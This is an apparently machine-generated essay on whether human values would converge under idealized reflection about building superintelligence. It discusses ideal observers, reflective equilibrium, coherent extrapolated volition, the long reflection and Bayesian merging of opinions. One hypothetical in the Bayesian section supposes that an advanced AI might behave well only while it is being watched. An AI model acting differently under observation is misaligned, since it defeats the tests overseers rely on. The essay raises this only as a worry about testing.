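# Whether human values would converge under idealized reflection on building superintelligence

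## Stating the claim that is to be judged

The claim is that everyone would reach the same answer about whether to build superintelligence if they reflected on it with full information, no errors of reasoning and ample time. Nobody has reflected under these idealized conditions, so no one can test the claim directly. The evidence has to come from philosophical argument, experiments in which people reflect a little, and the record of past disputes.

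Superintelligence is usually defined as an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. *What is "superintelligence"?*, from AISafety.info, takes this definition from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A chess program that outplays every human does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Other definitions differ slightly. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, sets the bar at outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives no precise definition because its argument does not need one. The question of whether people would agree on building superintelligence does not need one either. It arises because such a system could change everyone's life, for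 good or ill, so whoever builds it decides on behalf of people who object.

People disagree widely about whether to build superintelligence. Bostrom argues that people now alive could gain so much from it, chiefly through medicine, that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that the technology is safe and the public strongly supports it. This disagreement makes the idea of a consensus reached on reflection appealing. If people disagree out of ignorance and haste, more thinking would bring them to agree, and each person could regard the result as their own considered answer. Two proposals draw on this hope: a "long reflection", in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would work out its values before taking irreversible steps, and Eliezer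 Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. But if people disagree because of values that no amount of thinking would change, waiting will not produce agreement, and they will have to vote, bargain or compromise.

### Four choices

The claim that human values would converge is too vague to judge until we specify who converges, on what, how closely, and whether they would also act on the result. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity is likely to steer towards a very good future, considers a demanding version in which most people with power come to an accurate understanding of what makes the future good, and this understanding motivates them to pursue it. Accuracy requires more than agreement, since a whole society can agree and be wrong.

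The claim's plausibility depends heavily on who is supposed to converge. If it covers all humans, one persistent dissenter refutes it. If it covers only most humans, it could be true and a minority with enough computing power might still build superintelligence. The narrowest version covers only those in power. Forethought notes that some readers of its drafts thought even a global dictator would, under good conditions, work out what is truly valuable and bring most of it about. Agreement among those in power would settle what happens, but it would not give everyone else a reason to regard the decision as their own.

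What people converge on matters just as much. Value convergence means that they come to hold the same basic values, which are the things they care about for their own sake and the weight they give to each. Verdict convergence means that they come to the same answer on one question, perhaps for different reasons.

People with different values can agree on one question and disagree on another. A hedonist thinks that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain, while someone who believes in preference satisfaction thinks that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Forethought points out that both normally agree that good physical health is good for a person, although neither regards it as good in itself. They would vote the same way on whether to build a hospital. But they might disagree about what a society with almost unlimited means should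 give its members, because the hedonist could favour a state of uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the other would find little value in it. Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence, who include computer scientists, evangelical leaders and actors, may likewise agree sincerely on the statement but disagree on other questions.

People can also disagree about a particular practice while sharing the same basic values. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), one society accepts polygamy and another rejects it, but neither need be mistaken, because both may be applying the same basic principles to different conditions of life.

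Full information would end the quarrel over euthanasia, but some people with similar values would still disagree. An eighty-year-old and a twenty-year-old might each care only about living as long as possible and agree on every fact about superintelligence, including that it would probably cure ageing and that each year of further research makes it safer to build. The older person may not live through a long delay and so has reason to want it soon, while the younger one can wait. They have the same value in the sense that each prizes their own survival, but different values in the sense that each prizes a different life. Value convergence produces agreement about what to do only if people come to agree on whose good counts as well as on what is good.

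How closely people must agree depends on the decision they face. Forethought observes that two people who have both become classical utilitarians, meaning that they want the greatest possible total of pleasure over pain, could still disagree about what pleasure consists in, which experiences contain the most of it, and which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently. These disagreements would hardly affect decisions in a hospital. But in a civilization that could fill whole galaxies with whichever experiences it preferred, each might think the other's ideal would waste nearly all of that space.

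Deciding whether to build superintelligence involves deciding whether to build it at all, how soon, at what risk and under whose control, so agreement may be harder to reach than on a single yes-or-no question. People who agree that humanity should build it some day may still disagree by decades about when, which is enough to divide those who want to go ahead now from those who want a ban.

Even if people's values converged under reflection, the consensus might not change what anyone does, in which case it would be of philosophical interest but little practical use. Many people accept that they ought to give more to charity but do not give more. Similarly, someone could accept that they would oppose building superintelligence after long reflection, and still build it because they want the money or fear that a rival will build it first.

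Given these choices, two versions of the claim stand out. The strong version is that all humans, reflecting under ideal conditions, would hold basic values similar enough to agree on what kind of future to build, and would act on those values. The modest version is that most people would reach the same answer on whether and on what terms to build superintelligence, whatever their reasons, and would abide by it. If people also agreed on the facts, the strong version would imply the modest one. The modest version could be true even if the strong one were false, and a decision about superintelligence requires only the modest version, at least until people have to decide what to do with the system they have built.

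### Disagreement over facts and fundamental disagreement

Some moral disputes come from disagreement about how the world works. Others would continue even if the parties agreed on all the non-moral facts and made no errors of reasoning. These disagreements are fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "radical" in much the same way, for moral disagreements that would persist in ideal circumstances. Idealized reflection by definition removes disagreement over facts, so whether values would converge depends on how much fundamental disagreement there is.

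Capital punishment in the United States is a convenient case because the two main arguments for it are of different types. One is that the threat of execution deters murder, which is a question for research. The other is desert, the idea that a murderer ought to die for what he has done. Radelet and Akers (1996) remark in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* that no empirical study can determine whether this second argument is correct.

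Experts have come close to agreeing on the factual question of whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate. Radelet and Akers wrote to the 70 current and living former presidents of three American scholarly associations concerned with crime and law, and asked them to answer from the research literature and set aside their own opinion of the death penalty. Of the 67 who replied, 64 gave a view, and 56 of those (87.5%) thought that the death penalty does not lower the murder rate. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Death penalty doesn't deter killers, study finds* describes a second survey of leading criminologists, which put the figure at 88% in 2009. But in the 1970s an economist estimated that each execution had prevented eight murders, and people still cited this estimate in political debate twenty years later, despite heavy criticism from other scholars.

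In 1991 the polling firm Gallup found that 76% of Americans favoured the death penalty. When it asked the supporters to suppose that new evidence showed no deterrent effect, support fell to 52%. Taken at face value, the answers mean that such evidence would change the minds of about a third of supporters and leave the rest in favour.

Later polls cast doubt on how supporters of the death penalty described themselves in 1991. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, which collects data on capital punishment, the share of Americans who believed that the death penalty deters murder fell from 62% in 1985 to 34% in 2006. If the supporters had described themselves correctly, support should have dropped steeply. But it was 72% in 1985, according to Radelet and Akers, rose to 80% in 1994, and was still 69% in October 2007, according to a Gallup poll reported by the National District Attorneys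 Association (2008), a body of American prosecutors. The polls sampled different people, and much else changed in those two decades, so they cannot show how any one person responded to the evidence. They do suggest that people overestimate how much their moral verdicts depend on the facts they cite for them.

But we can't assume that everyone who stayed in favour disagrees fundamentally with opponents of the death penalty. Radelet and Akers point out that many respondents wrongly believe that a murderer who escapes execution will be free after a short sentence. When Gallup offered life imprisonment without parole as an alternative, support in the 1991 poll fell to 53%. Gallup asked about the two suppositions separately, so nobody knows how many people would have stayed in favour under both. Even those people might have been reasoning badly about what murderers deserve. A poll can identify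 possible fundamental disagreements, but to show that one really is fundamental, a researcher would have to rule out every relevant mistake, which is much harder.

### Moral realism and moral anti-realism

Beliefs about convergence often follow from beliefs about what morality is. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, if Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric disagrees, at least one of them is mistaken, as in a disagreement about the age of the Earth. Realism gives people something to converge on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher David Wiggins, who held that a truth will command convergence under favourable circumstances. Derek Parfit thought it reasonable to hope for convergence in ethics because people have pursued moral reasoning free of religion for only a short time. But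 a realist may also hold that people can discover only some moral truths, or that some moral questions have no correct answer. Forethought warns that a moral truth independent of human wishes might seem alien to most people, who might recognize it but decline to follow it, or avoid learning it in the first place.

Moral anti-realism is the denial of moral realism. Nihilists think that there are no moral facts at all. Non-cognitivists think that a moral conviction is an attitude, such as a dislike or a desire, so Jane and Eric's dispute is a clash of attitudes in which neither need have a false belief. Relativists think that the truth of a moral claim varies with the standards of a person or a society. Some philosophers class views on which moral truth depends on people's attitudes as a weak form of realism, but here they count as anti-realist because they too leave no independent truth for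 everyone to find. An anti-realist would expect people to converge only to the extent that they start with similar attitudes and reflect in similar ways. Humans have much in common, which might be enough for some agreement, but Forethought doubts that it would lead different people to exactly the same values.

If there are moral truths that any good reasoner can find, then intelligent aliens and AI systems should arrive at them, just as humans should, despite very different starting points. If agreement comes from shared human nature, humans might converge only with one another. Either kind of convergence would be enough for a decision that humans have to make about superintelligence. Neither moral realism nor anti-realism alone settles whether humans would converge, since a realist can think moral truths are too hard for people to find, and an anti-realist can think humans are alike enough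 to agree. We can therefore look for signs of convergence without first deciding which theory is right.

That search has to begin with defining idealized reflection, since a prediction about where a process ends means little until the process is defined. Next come the arguments for and against convergence, and then the closest available tests: experiments with reflection and deliberation, comparisons between cultures, and the history of moral controversies. Those results help separate the parts of the dispute over superintelligence that facts could settle from the parts they could not. The remaining topics are a case in which people share every fact and differ only in their values, who would do the reflecting, and how advice from AI would affect it.

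## Choosing what counts as idealized reflection

Philosophers have described idealized reflection in several ways, and people might converge under one description and stay divided under another. Some philosophers imagine a perfect judge. Others ask what an actual person would want after correcting their mistakes, or describe a discussion that a whole society could hold. Under each description, the people who reflect improve in some ways, such as by knowing more, but stay the same in others, such as in the tastes their upbringing shaped. Any differences that remain can keep their values from converging.

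### Ideal judges and better-informed selves

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to claim that an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. The observer has no personal stake in the outcome or special feelings for particular people, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. To find out whether an act is right, a person tries to come as close as they can to this condition and notices how they react.

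Firth's proposal assumes that ideal observers would converge. It makes an act right only if any ideal observer would approve of it, so it gives no answer when two of them would react differently. Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, soon objected that two people could have every trait on Firth's list and still react differently, because the list leaves out some of what affects a person's reactions.

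Brandt's own account, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), begins with the desires a person already has. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the moments when they matter, while nobody praises, scolds or lectures them. Some desires and fears fade under this treatment. A man who dreads all dogs because one bit him as a child may lose his dread by repeatedly reminding himself how few dogs bite. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this treatment. He kept moral language out of it so that the result would not depend on the values of whoever ran it. His account leaves open whether people's values would converge, since people begin with different desires and the same ones need not survive in everyone.

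The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what a person has reason to do is what a fully rational version of them would want them to do in their actual circumstances. This version has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes adding and dropping desires until the whole set makes sense together. The fully rational self is an adviser and need not be a model to copy. It could safely keep wine in the house, but would advise an actual self who drinks too much to keep none. Smith built convergence into the idea of a reason, so if fully rational people would not all want the same thing done in the same circumstances, there would be no moral facts. He hoped that they would agree but accepted that they might not.

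### Reflective equilibrium

The political philosopher John Rawls described a method that people can use in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with the moral judgments that they are most confident of and that they made calmly, with nothing to gain. They look for principles that would explain those judgments. Where a principle and a judgment clash, they revise whichever convinces them less, and they continue until their principles and judgments fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium.

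Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow kind, a person looks only for the principles that best fit the judgments they already hold, with minor corrections, so two people who start far apart will probably finish far apart. In the wide kind, each person also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them, and may change their mind radically. Everyone is exposed to the same arguments, but each person still weighs them against the judgments they find convincing. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same conclusions.

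### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, wanted a goal that programmers could give to a superintelligence without imposing their own values on everyone else. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains what he means by "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. On harder questions, finding out someone's volition means predicting how they would change as they learned and matured.

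The AI would make this prediction for all of humanity, assuming that people knew more, thought faster (which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better), were more like the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". Under the third condition, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at his wish once the hatred faded, the killing is not part of his volition. The fourth means the prediction covers how people influence one another as well as what each would think alone. The AI would act on the results only where they agree.

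Yudkowsky names three things that make such predictions less trustworthy. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would agree once it was explained, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

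Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, although before he published he came to doubt that such rules belonged in the starting design. Under that suggestion, if humanity remained divided about a drastic step, it would tend not to take it.

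Despite its name, the proposal leaves open whether people's values would converge. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that everyone would come to accept a single moral theory, and if people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, he wanted the AI to stop safely instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, gives the example that people might agree that they do not want a machine to turn them into paperclips but never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and leave the second alone. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) also warns against assuming that the proposal needs or would produce complete agreement.

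Critics think it still expects too much. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that the idea makes all moral disagreement seem to result from misunderstanding, too little thinking, or impulses that our best selves would reject. This objection is fair against the hope that most wishes would agree, but weaker against the rule of acting only where they do.

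The online essay *CEV*, named after the proposal's initials, argues that people resemble one another more in immediate, concrete choices than in their distant ideals, so agreement becomes harder the further we extrapolate towards the people they wish they were. A reader replied that it would be better to find out what humanity agrees on now and extrapolate only that. Extrapolating first and then looking for agreement could give a different result from doing the reverse, and the phrase "if we knew more" doesn't specify which order to use.

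People cannot run coherent extrapolated volition before deciding whether to build superintelligence, because only a superintelligence could carry it out. They can still use it to define idealized reflection for that decision, but they would have to guess its result.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) idealize the circumstances in which people think and leave the people much as they are. Ord makes the long reflection the second of three stages, after humanity has secured its safety and before it builds the future it has chosen. The reflection would last as long as needed. Ordinary life would continue while people debated in public across many fields of knowledge, and humanity would put off any step it could not undo. MacAskill treats a similarly stable and safe world as an ideal to approximate, chiefly by keeping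 options open and letting different moral outlooks compete.

Neither of them relies on convergence being certain. Ord hopes for a final answer but allows that reason might be unable to settle some disputes, in which case humanity should look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views.

Proposing a long reflection on whether to build superintelligence already partly settles the question, because building it may be irreversible and humanity would have to wait while it reflected. The wait favours people who want delay over those who expect to die before the reflection ends, even though the second group might have won the argument if it had taken no time.

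### Defining the ideal by its answer

If someone claims that all informed and careful people would agree, but dismisses anyone who still disagrees as not yet informed or careful enough, the claim becomes true by definition and we can learn nothing about people from it. Few writers do this openly, but it can happen gradually as they adjust their account of good reflection.

If a method of extrapolating people's wishes found no agreement anywhere, not even on avoiding a world turned into paperclips, Arbital recommends concluding that the method was silly and rethinking it. This is sensible in an extreme case, just as we would distrust a thermometer that showed ice to be hot. But designers who kept trying new methods until one produced agreement would not have learned that people agree. Arbital warns against taking a dozen tries, because the attempt that finally passed would probably be the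 first one whose faults nobody could see.

In the other example, Arbital imagines that 90% of humanity, after full reflection, would approve of a world in which they could own and mistreat artificial people. To guard against this, the project's contributors would have their own wishes extrapolated and could use them to veto the result. If they did, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's thinking that would disregard everyone else if they had unchecked power. The safeguard may be a good one, but agreement among those who passed such a test would show only that values converge among people who already care about others.

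Choosing a reflection procedure without looking at its answer is hard. Arbital considers what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence to work out what they would want on reflection. If they had checked the result first, they might have been appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle and overruled it, but if they hadn't checked, a programming error could have destroyed them. We face the same problem whenever a procedure gives an answer we find repugnant, since we cannot be sure whether the procedure is wrong or we are.

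A partial solution is to use only improvements that we can describe without mentioning any moral conclusion. We can check that someone has the right figures, has made no logical mistakes and has slept enough, whatever they decide. Brandt designed his method with this in mind. Requirements such as empathy, impartiality and freedom from bias are harder to defend this way, because people with different values disagree about how much of each a good judge would have.

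### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Most of these accounts require full information, but David Sobel argued in 1994 that this requirement makes less sense than it seems to. To compare the lives open to someone, an ideal adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. If the adviser lived them one after another and remembered them all, the earlier lives would affect how the later ones felt. Someone who remembers a life of luxury, for example, cannot feel what a simple life is like for a person who has known nothing else. If the adviser instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, they would have many verdicts, each from a self with different tastes, and no obvious way to rank them.

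Connie Rosati added in 1995 that some ways of life make sense only to a person with a particular character. A timid person cannot appreciate a daring life as a daring person does, and nobody can be thoroughly timid and thoroughly daring at once. Someone who could appreciate every life might differ so much from the actual person that the actual person would have no reason to take their advice. Sobel had a related worry that an adviser used to a vastly better existence might recommend death because the actual person's life seemed so poor by comparison.

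A reader's comment on Arbital replies to this last worry. If we give the adviser only knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources, the adviser will see that person as misinformed but able to improve, rather than hopeless. This restriction also helps answer Rosati's objection, since the adviser stays recognizably the same person. It seems reasonable for a decision about superintelligence, which does not require anyone to compare every possible life. But it does not fully answer Sobel. Whether someone would want to live for centuries, or in a society where machines did all the work, depends partly on what such a life is like, and people could imagine it differently without getting any facts wrong.

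### Choosing which idealization to trust

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was long drawn to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. He came to doubt that this view could provide an authoritative standard, partly because the choice of idealization is circular. We cannot choose the procedure that leads to the right values, because on this view the procedure is what makes the values right. We could let people use whatever procedure they now favour, but many are torn between several, and some favour bad ones, such as a procedure that protects their present beliefs from challenge. We could let them use the procedure they would favour after idealization, but finding out which one that is already requires an idealization. It also doesn't help much if people approve of a procedure after going through it, since successfully brainwashed people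 would approve too.

The result may also be indeterminate, with no single answer to what the person would value, because someone who read the same books or had the same experiences in another order might end up with other values. Any time limit also looks arbitrary, since a million years of thought might expose mistakes that a thousand had missed. More thinking does not fix every flawed process, either. *coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an online essay, asks what kind of environment is sufficient for wisdom to grow, and argues that coherent extrapolated volition has no theory of what can become wise.

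Carlsmith's example of a novel shows how people can disagree about which changes to their values to trust. Suppose the novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes, and if she doesn't, she will go on thinking it corrupts people. She can know all of this in advance and still not know whether an ideal reflector would read the book. Two altruists might give different answers, and no further fact would settle their disagreement.

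There are good replies to these problems, though none solves them completely. Moral realists can avoid the circularity, because for them the ideal procedure is the one that best leads people to moral truths that exist independently of it. But they still have to work out which procedure that is, without a list of known truths to check its results against.

Another reply is to improve people's reflection in small steps. People might begin by getting more sleep, time and information, which nearly everyone would welcome, and then use their improved judgment to decide together what to improve next. The early steps are easy to trust, but later ones may not be, because small changes that each seem acceptable can take people far from where they started, and a different series of changes could take them somewhere else.

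A third reply, which Carlsmith partly accepts, is that we can live with some vagueness. Even if a person's possible idealized selves disagree, hardly any of them would devote their life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for this person on any reasonable procedure. Similarly, almost all procedures might lead people to converge on rejecting a hasty superintelligence project that was very likely to kill everyone for little gain, but leave them divided over how much risk to take for large benefits.

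### The same cases in a different order

The order in which a person considers cases can matter even when she makes no factual mistakes. Suppose Ana has three commitments that sometimes conflict. The strongest is never to use a person as a mere means of saving others, the next strongest is to save as many lives as possible, and the weakest is never to kill an innocent person. In each case, she follows the strongest commitment that applies, then gives up any commitment that would have required the opposite.

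Ana considers two well-known cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and she can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, she can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge. His body will stop the trolley, but he will die.

Suppose she considers the switch case first. Diverting the trolley would not use the man on the side track, because the five would be just as safe if he were not there. Her strongest commitment therefore does not apply, so she follows the principle of saving as many lives as possible and diverts the trolley. Since this kills an innocent person, she gives up the rule against killing. Then she considers the footbridge case. Pushing the man would use him as a means, so she refuses, and she gives up the principle of saving as many lives as possible because it required pushing him. She is left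 with only the rule against using people.

Now suppose she meets the footbridge case first. She refuses to push the man, for the same reason, and gives up the principle of saving as many lives as possible. She keeps the rule against killing, because it also forbids pushing him. When she comes to the switch case, that rule is the only remaining commitment that applies, so she lets the trolley kill the five. She is left with two rules, one against using people and one against killing them.

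Either way, Ana thinks it wrong to push the man. But she thinks diverting the trolley is wrong if she began with the footbridge case, and has no objection to it if she began with the switch case. In both orders she started with the same commitments, of the same strength, and followed the same rule.

Under a better rule, Ana would limit a commitment that loses instead of abandoning it. For example, she could decide to save as many lives as possible except where that means using someone. She would then divert the trolley and refuse to push the man, whichever case came first. She would reach the same view if she considered both cases before revising anything. So path dependence is sometimes only a sign of poor reflection, and one example does not show that it would survive under ideal conditions.

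But the better rule works because Ana's commitments keep their original strength. If vividly imagining the push made her more horrified by killing in general, she might later refuse to divert the trolley too, and going back over the cases would not restore her earlier feelings. The order in which real people consider trolley cases does affect their judgments. Whether it would still do so after ideal reflection depends on how far thinking about a case changes the person.

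### What to fix in advance

To judge whether people would converge on superintelligence, we should first decide what counts as reflection. Information is the easiest part to specify. Everyone should know the chance that people would lose control of the system, what it would do for medicine, and how much safer each year of delay would make the system. We should also say whether they know what life afterwards would feel like, since Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply there. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would rather hold AI systems to fixed standards such as accuracy and honesty than to humanity's extrapolated wishes. They point out that we can already check accuracy and competence against the outside world. We cannot check what humanity would want in the same way.

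The reflection also needs a limit on its length that does not depend on its result. If people may stop only when they agree, they will either agree or never stop, and we would learn little from either outcome. We should also say whether the reflection is imagined or actual, because only actual reflection takes time, during which people age and rivals may go ahead with building superintelligence.

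If everyone hears about the risk of extinction before the diseases superintelligence might cure, any agreement they reach may be due partly to the order. It is better to imagine the reflection repeated with the arguments in many different orders, and to count only the conclusions that people reach in nearly all of them.

Advisers raise a similar problem, especially if they are AI systems, because a sufficiently persuasive adviser could get everyone to agree on any opinion. A useful check is to ask whether the same methods would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. If so, the agreement is evidence of the adviser's skill rather than of what people value. This check would miss cases like Carlsmith's novel, which persuades its readers through its content.

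The most important choice is which changes to a person to allow. Removing someone's partiality towards themselves and their family changes their values, whereas correcting their arithmetic does not. The eighty-year-old who wants superintelligence soon and the twenty-year-old who can wait each care only about their own survival. Firth's observer has no personal stake in the outcome, so if both became ideal observers, neither would give their own life special weight and they would stop disagreeing. Under Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, both might learn every relevant fact, keep their wish to live, and still disagree about when to build superintelligence.

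## Weighing the arguments that reflection brings moral views together

Supporters of convergence have more to prove if reflection leaves people's personal interests in place than if it turns everyone into an impartial observer of the kind Firth described. They usually begin with factual disagreements, where more information has an obvious effect.

### Settling the facts

If much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts, and people who reason well and see the same evidence come to agree about facts, then ideal reflection would remove much moral disagreement. The disputes over euthanasia and the death penalty give the first premise some support. The second has a mathematical basis in Bayes' rule. Under this rule, a rational person revises the odds they gave a hypothesis by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis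 is true than if it is false.

Suppose Leo and Mira disagree about whether a proposed method of controlling a superintelligence would work. Leo gives it a 10% chance and Mira 90%, so his odds are 1 to 9 and hers are 9 to 1. Then both see test results that are 1,000 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. Leo's odds become 1,000 to 9, or about 99.1%, and Mira's become 9,000 to 1, or about 99.99%. The gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to less than one.

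In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result, known as the merging of opinions. Nielsen and Stewart explain its conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Two people must revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule using the same evidence, which must keep growing until it answers every question they are considering. For both to expect agreement, neither may give zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, a condition called mutual absolute continuity. Each person then gives probability 1 to the largest gap between their probabilities, across all events, shrinking towards zero.

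The condition about zero probabilities is harder to meet than it looks. Someone who gives a hypothesis no chance will never change their mind about it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary for *merging of opinions*. When a quantity could take any value in a continuous range, such as an exact length of time, a person has to give some possibilities zero probability, and Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require different people to choose the same ones.

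The theorem also describes the long run, which can take many observations to reach. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, simulates two people who start by giving a coin an 11% and an 89% chance of landing heads. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their estimates are about one percentage point apart. The first superintelligence can be built only once, so people can't estimate its chance of disaster from repeated trials.

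With less evidence, rational people can even move further apart. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, one polling expert gives a party a 42% chance of winning an election and another gives it 58%. Then both learn which candidates won the primaries. Without either of them making a mistake, the first lowers the estimate to 33%, thinking the party has chosen its weaker candidate, and the second raises it to 67%, thinking the party has chosen its stronger one.

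The same could happen to Leo and Mira, who moved together only because they agreed on how strongly the test results favoured the method. Suppose instead that both expect a sound method to pass the tests 99% of the time, but they disagree about faulty ones. Mira thinks a faulty method would pass 1% of the time, while Leo thinks it would pass 99% of the time, because an advanced system might behave well whenever it was being watched. When the method passes, Mira goes from 90% to 99.9% and Leo stays at 10%. They could look for evidence about how faulty systems behave in tests, but they might disagree about how to interpret that too. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that if people are even slightly unsure how to interpret what they observe, their beliefs may still differ after infinitely many observations.

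But suppose Leo and Mira do end up 99.1% and 99.99% confident that the method works. Bayes' rule has changed what they believe, but neither it nor the theorem changes how much risk they will accept. Suppose also that everyone will die if the method fails and life will be much better if it works, and that Leo would accept a risk of up to 10% and Mira up to 0.001%. Before the tests, Leo put the risk at 90% and Mira at 10%, so both would refuse to build the system. Afterwards, Leo puts it at 0.9% and wants to go ahead. Mira puts it at about 0.011%, eleven times what she will accept, so she still refuses. They now disagree about whether to build the system, even though their estimates of the risk are closer than before.

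A second set of results as strong as the first would cut Mira's estimate to about one in nine million, and she would then agree to build it. So people with different limits reach the same verdict when the risk is above everyone's limit or below everyone's limit. When the risk falls between their limits, they can agree on its size and still disagree about whether to build.

How much risk people will accept depends on what they want. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should stop developing AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, describes a version of his model in which AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year and people gain the same amount of wellbeing each time their consumption doubles. These people would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption.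 People whose gains shrank with each doubling would accept a smaller risk, given the same facts.

### Error, bias and self-interest

Few philosophers think that learning the facts would end all moral disagreement. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, calls this overwhelmingly unlikely, even though it would help his defense of moral realism. Teaching a Nazi that Jews feel pain and humiliation as much as anyone else would not make him a supporter of human rights, and teaching everyone the biology of the fetus would not end the dispute over abortion.

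Supporters of convergence can reply that the remaining disagreement comes from faults in people's thinking. If ideal reflection would correct those faults, and nothing else causes disagreement, people would agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several faults that philosophers have blamed. Richard Boyd stressed false beliefs about non-moral facts, and Michael Smith stressed distortions like those that cause disputes in science. David Brink thought people had not reflected systematically enough on their moral beliefs. Thomas Nagel suggested that self-interest makes people resist moral views that would put them in the wrong.

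Enoch thinks self-interest is an especially powerful explanation of moral disagreement. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give away almost all their money to relieve famine. Accepting this means either giving up nearly everything one owns or admitting to living very immorally, so we would expect most people to reject it even if it were true. Self-interest also explains why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics, where little usually depends on the answer. When a result in mathematics does affect someone's promotion, or one in biology threatens a religious institution, people disagree more there too. Moral views also tend to follow interests, and Enoch remarks that it would have been surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had seen nothing wrong with it.

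Moral views do tend to follow people's interests, but this does not show that people would agree if their interests stopped influencing them. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. If ways of life do form people's values, moral views would follow interests just as closely, but there need be no shared view for reflection to uncover. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to see what people think after their interests have changed or disappeared. Self-interest also has little to do with some disputes. Most Americans who answer polls about the death penalty will never be involved in an execution, yet they still disagree about it.

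Self-interest can also either distort a person's reasoning or be part of what they value. If the prospect of getting rich leads the owner of an AI company to believe that building superintelligence soon is best for everyone, he is reasoning badly, and reflection should correct this. An eighty-year-old who wants it soon because she wants to live, and says so, has made no mistake. Correcting the first kind of self-interest would make the dispute more honest and perhaps smaller, but people who openly wanted different things for themselves would still disagree.

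People also disagree about what counts as a fault. Many philosophers treat the influence of emotion on moral judgment as a distortion, but others think emotions help us notice what matters. They would disagree, for example, about whether someone horrified by the idea of machines taking over most human work should set that feeling aside. Forethought describes a type of error that avoids this problem. An error is "transparent" if the person who made it recognizes it once somebody points it out. Correcting only transparent errors is fair to everyone, but it leaves in place any disagreement in which neither side can see its mistake.

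Enoch admits that his explanations are only sketches, but they are enough to show that moral truths could exist even though people disagree about them. If he is right, we cannot infer from today's disagreements that people have fundamentally different values. To show that people would converge, we would also need to know that errors explain nearly all the disagreement that differing beliefs about the facts do not, and nobody has shown this.

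### The youth of secular ethics

Professional philosophers seem to be a counterexample to convergence, since they have training and time, and they know one another's arguments. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much wellbeing they produce, still disagree with followers of Immanuel Kant, who think some acts are wrong however much good they do. Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that secular moral philosophy is young. He argued that religion had constrained moral inquiry, much as it had held back the study of nature before the scientific revolution, so ethicists might yet come to agree as scientists have.

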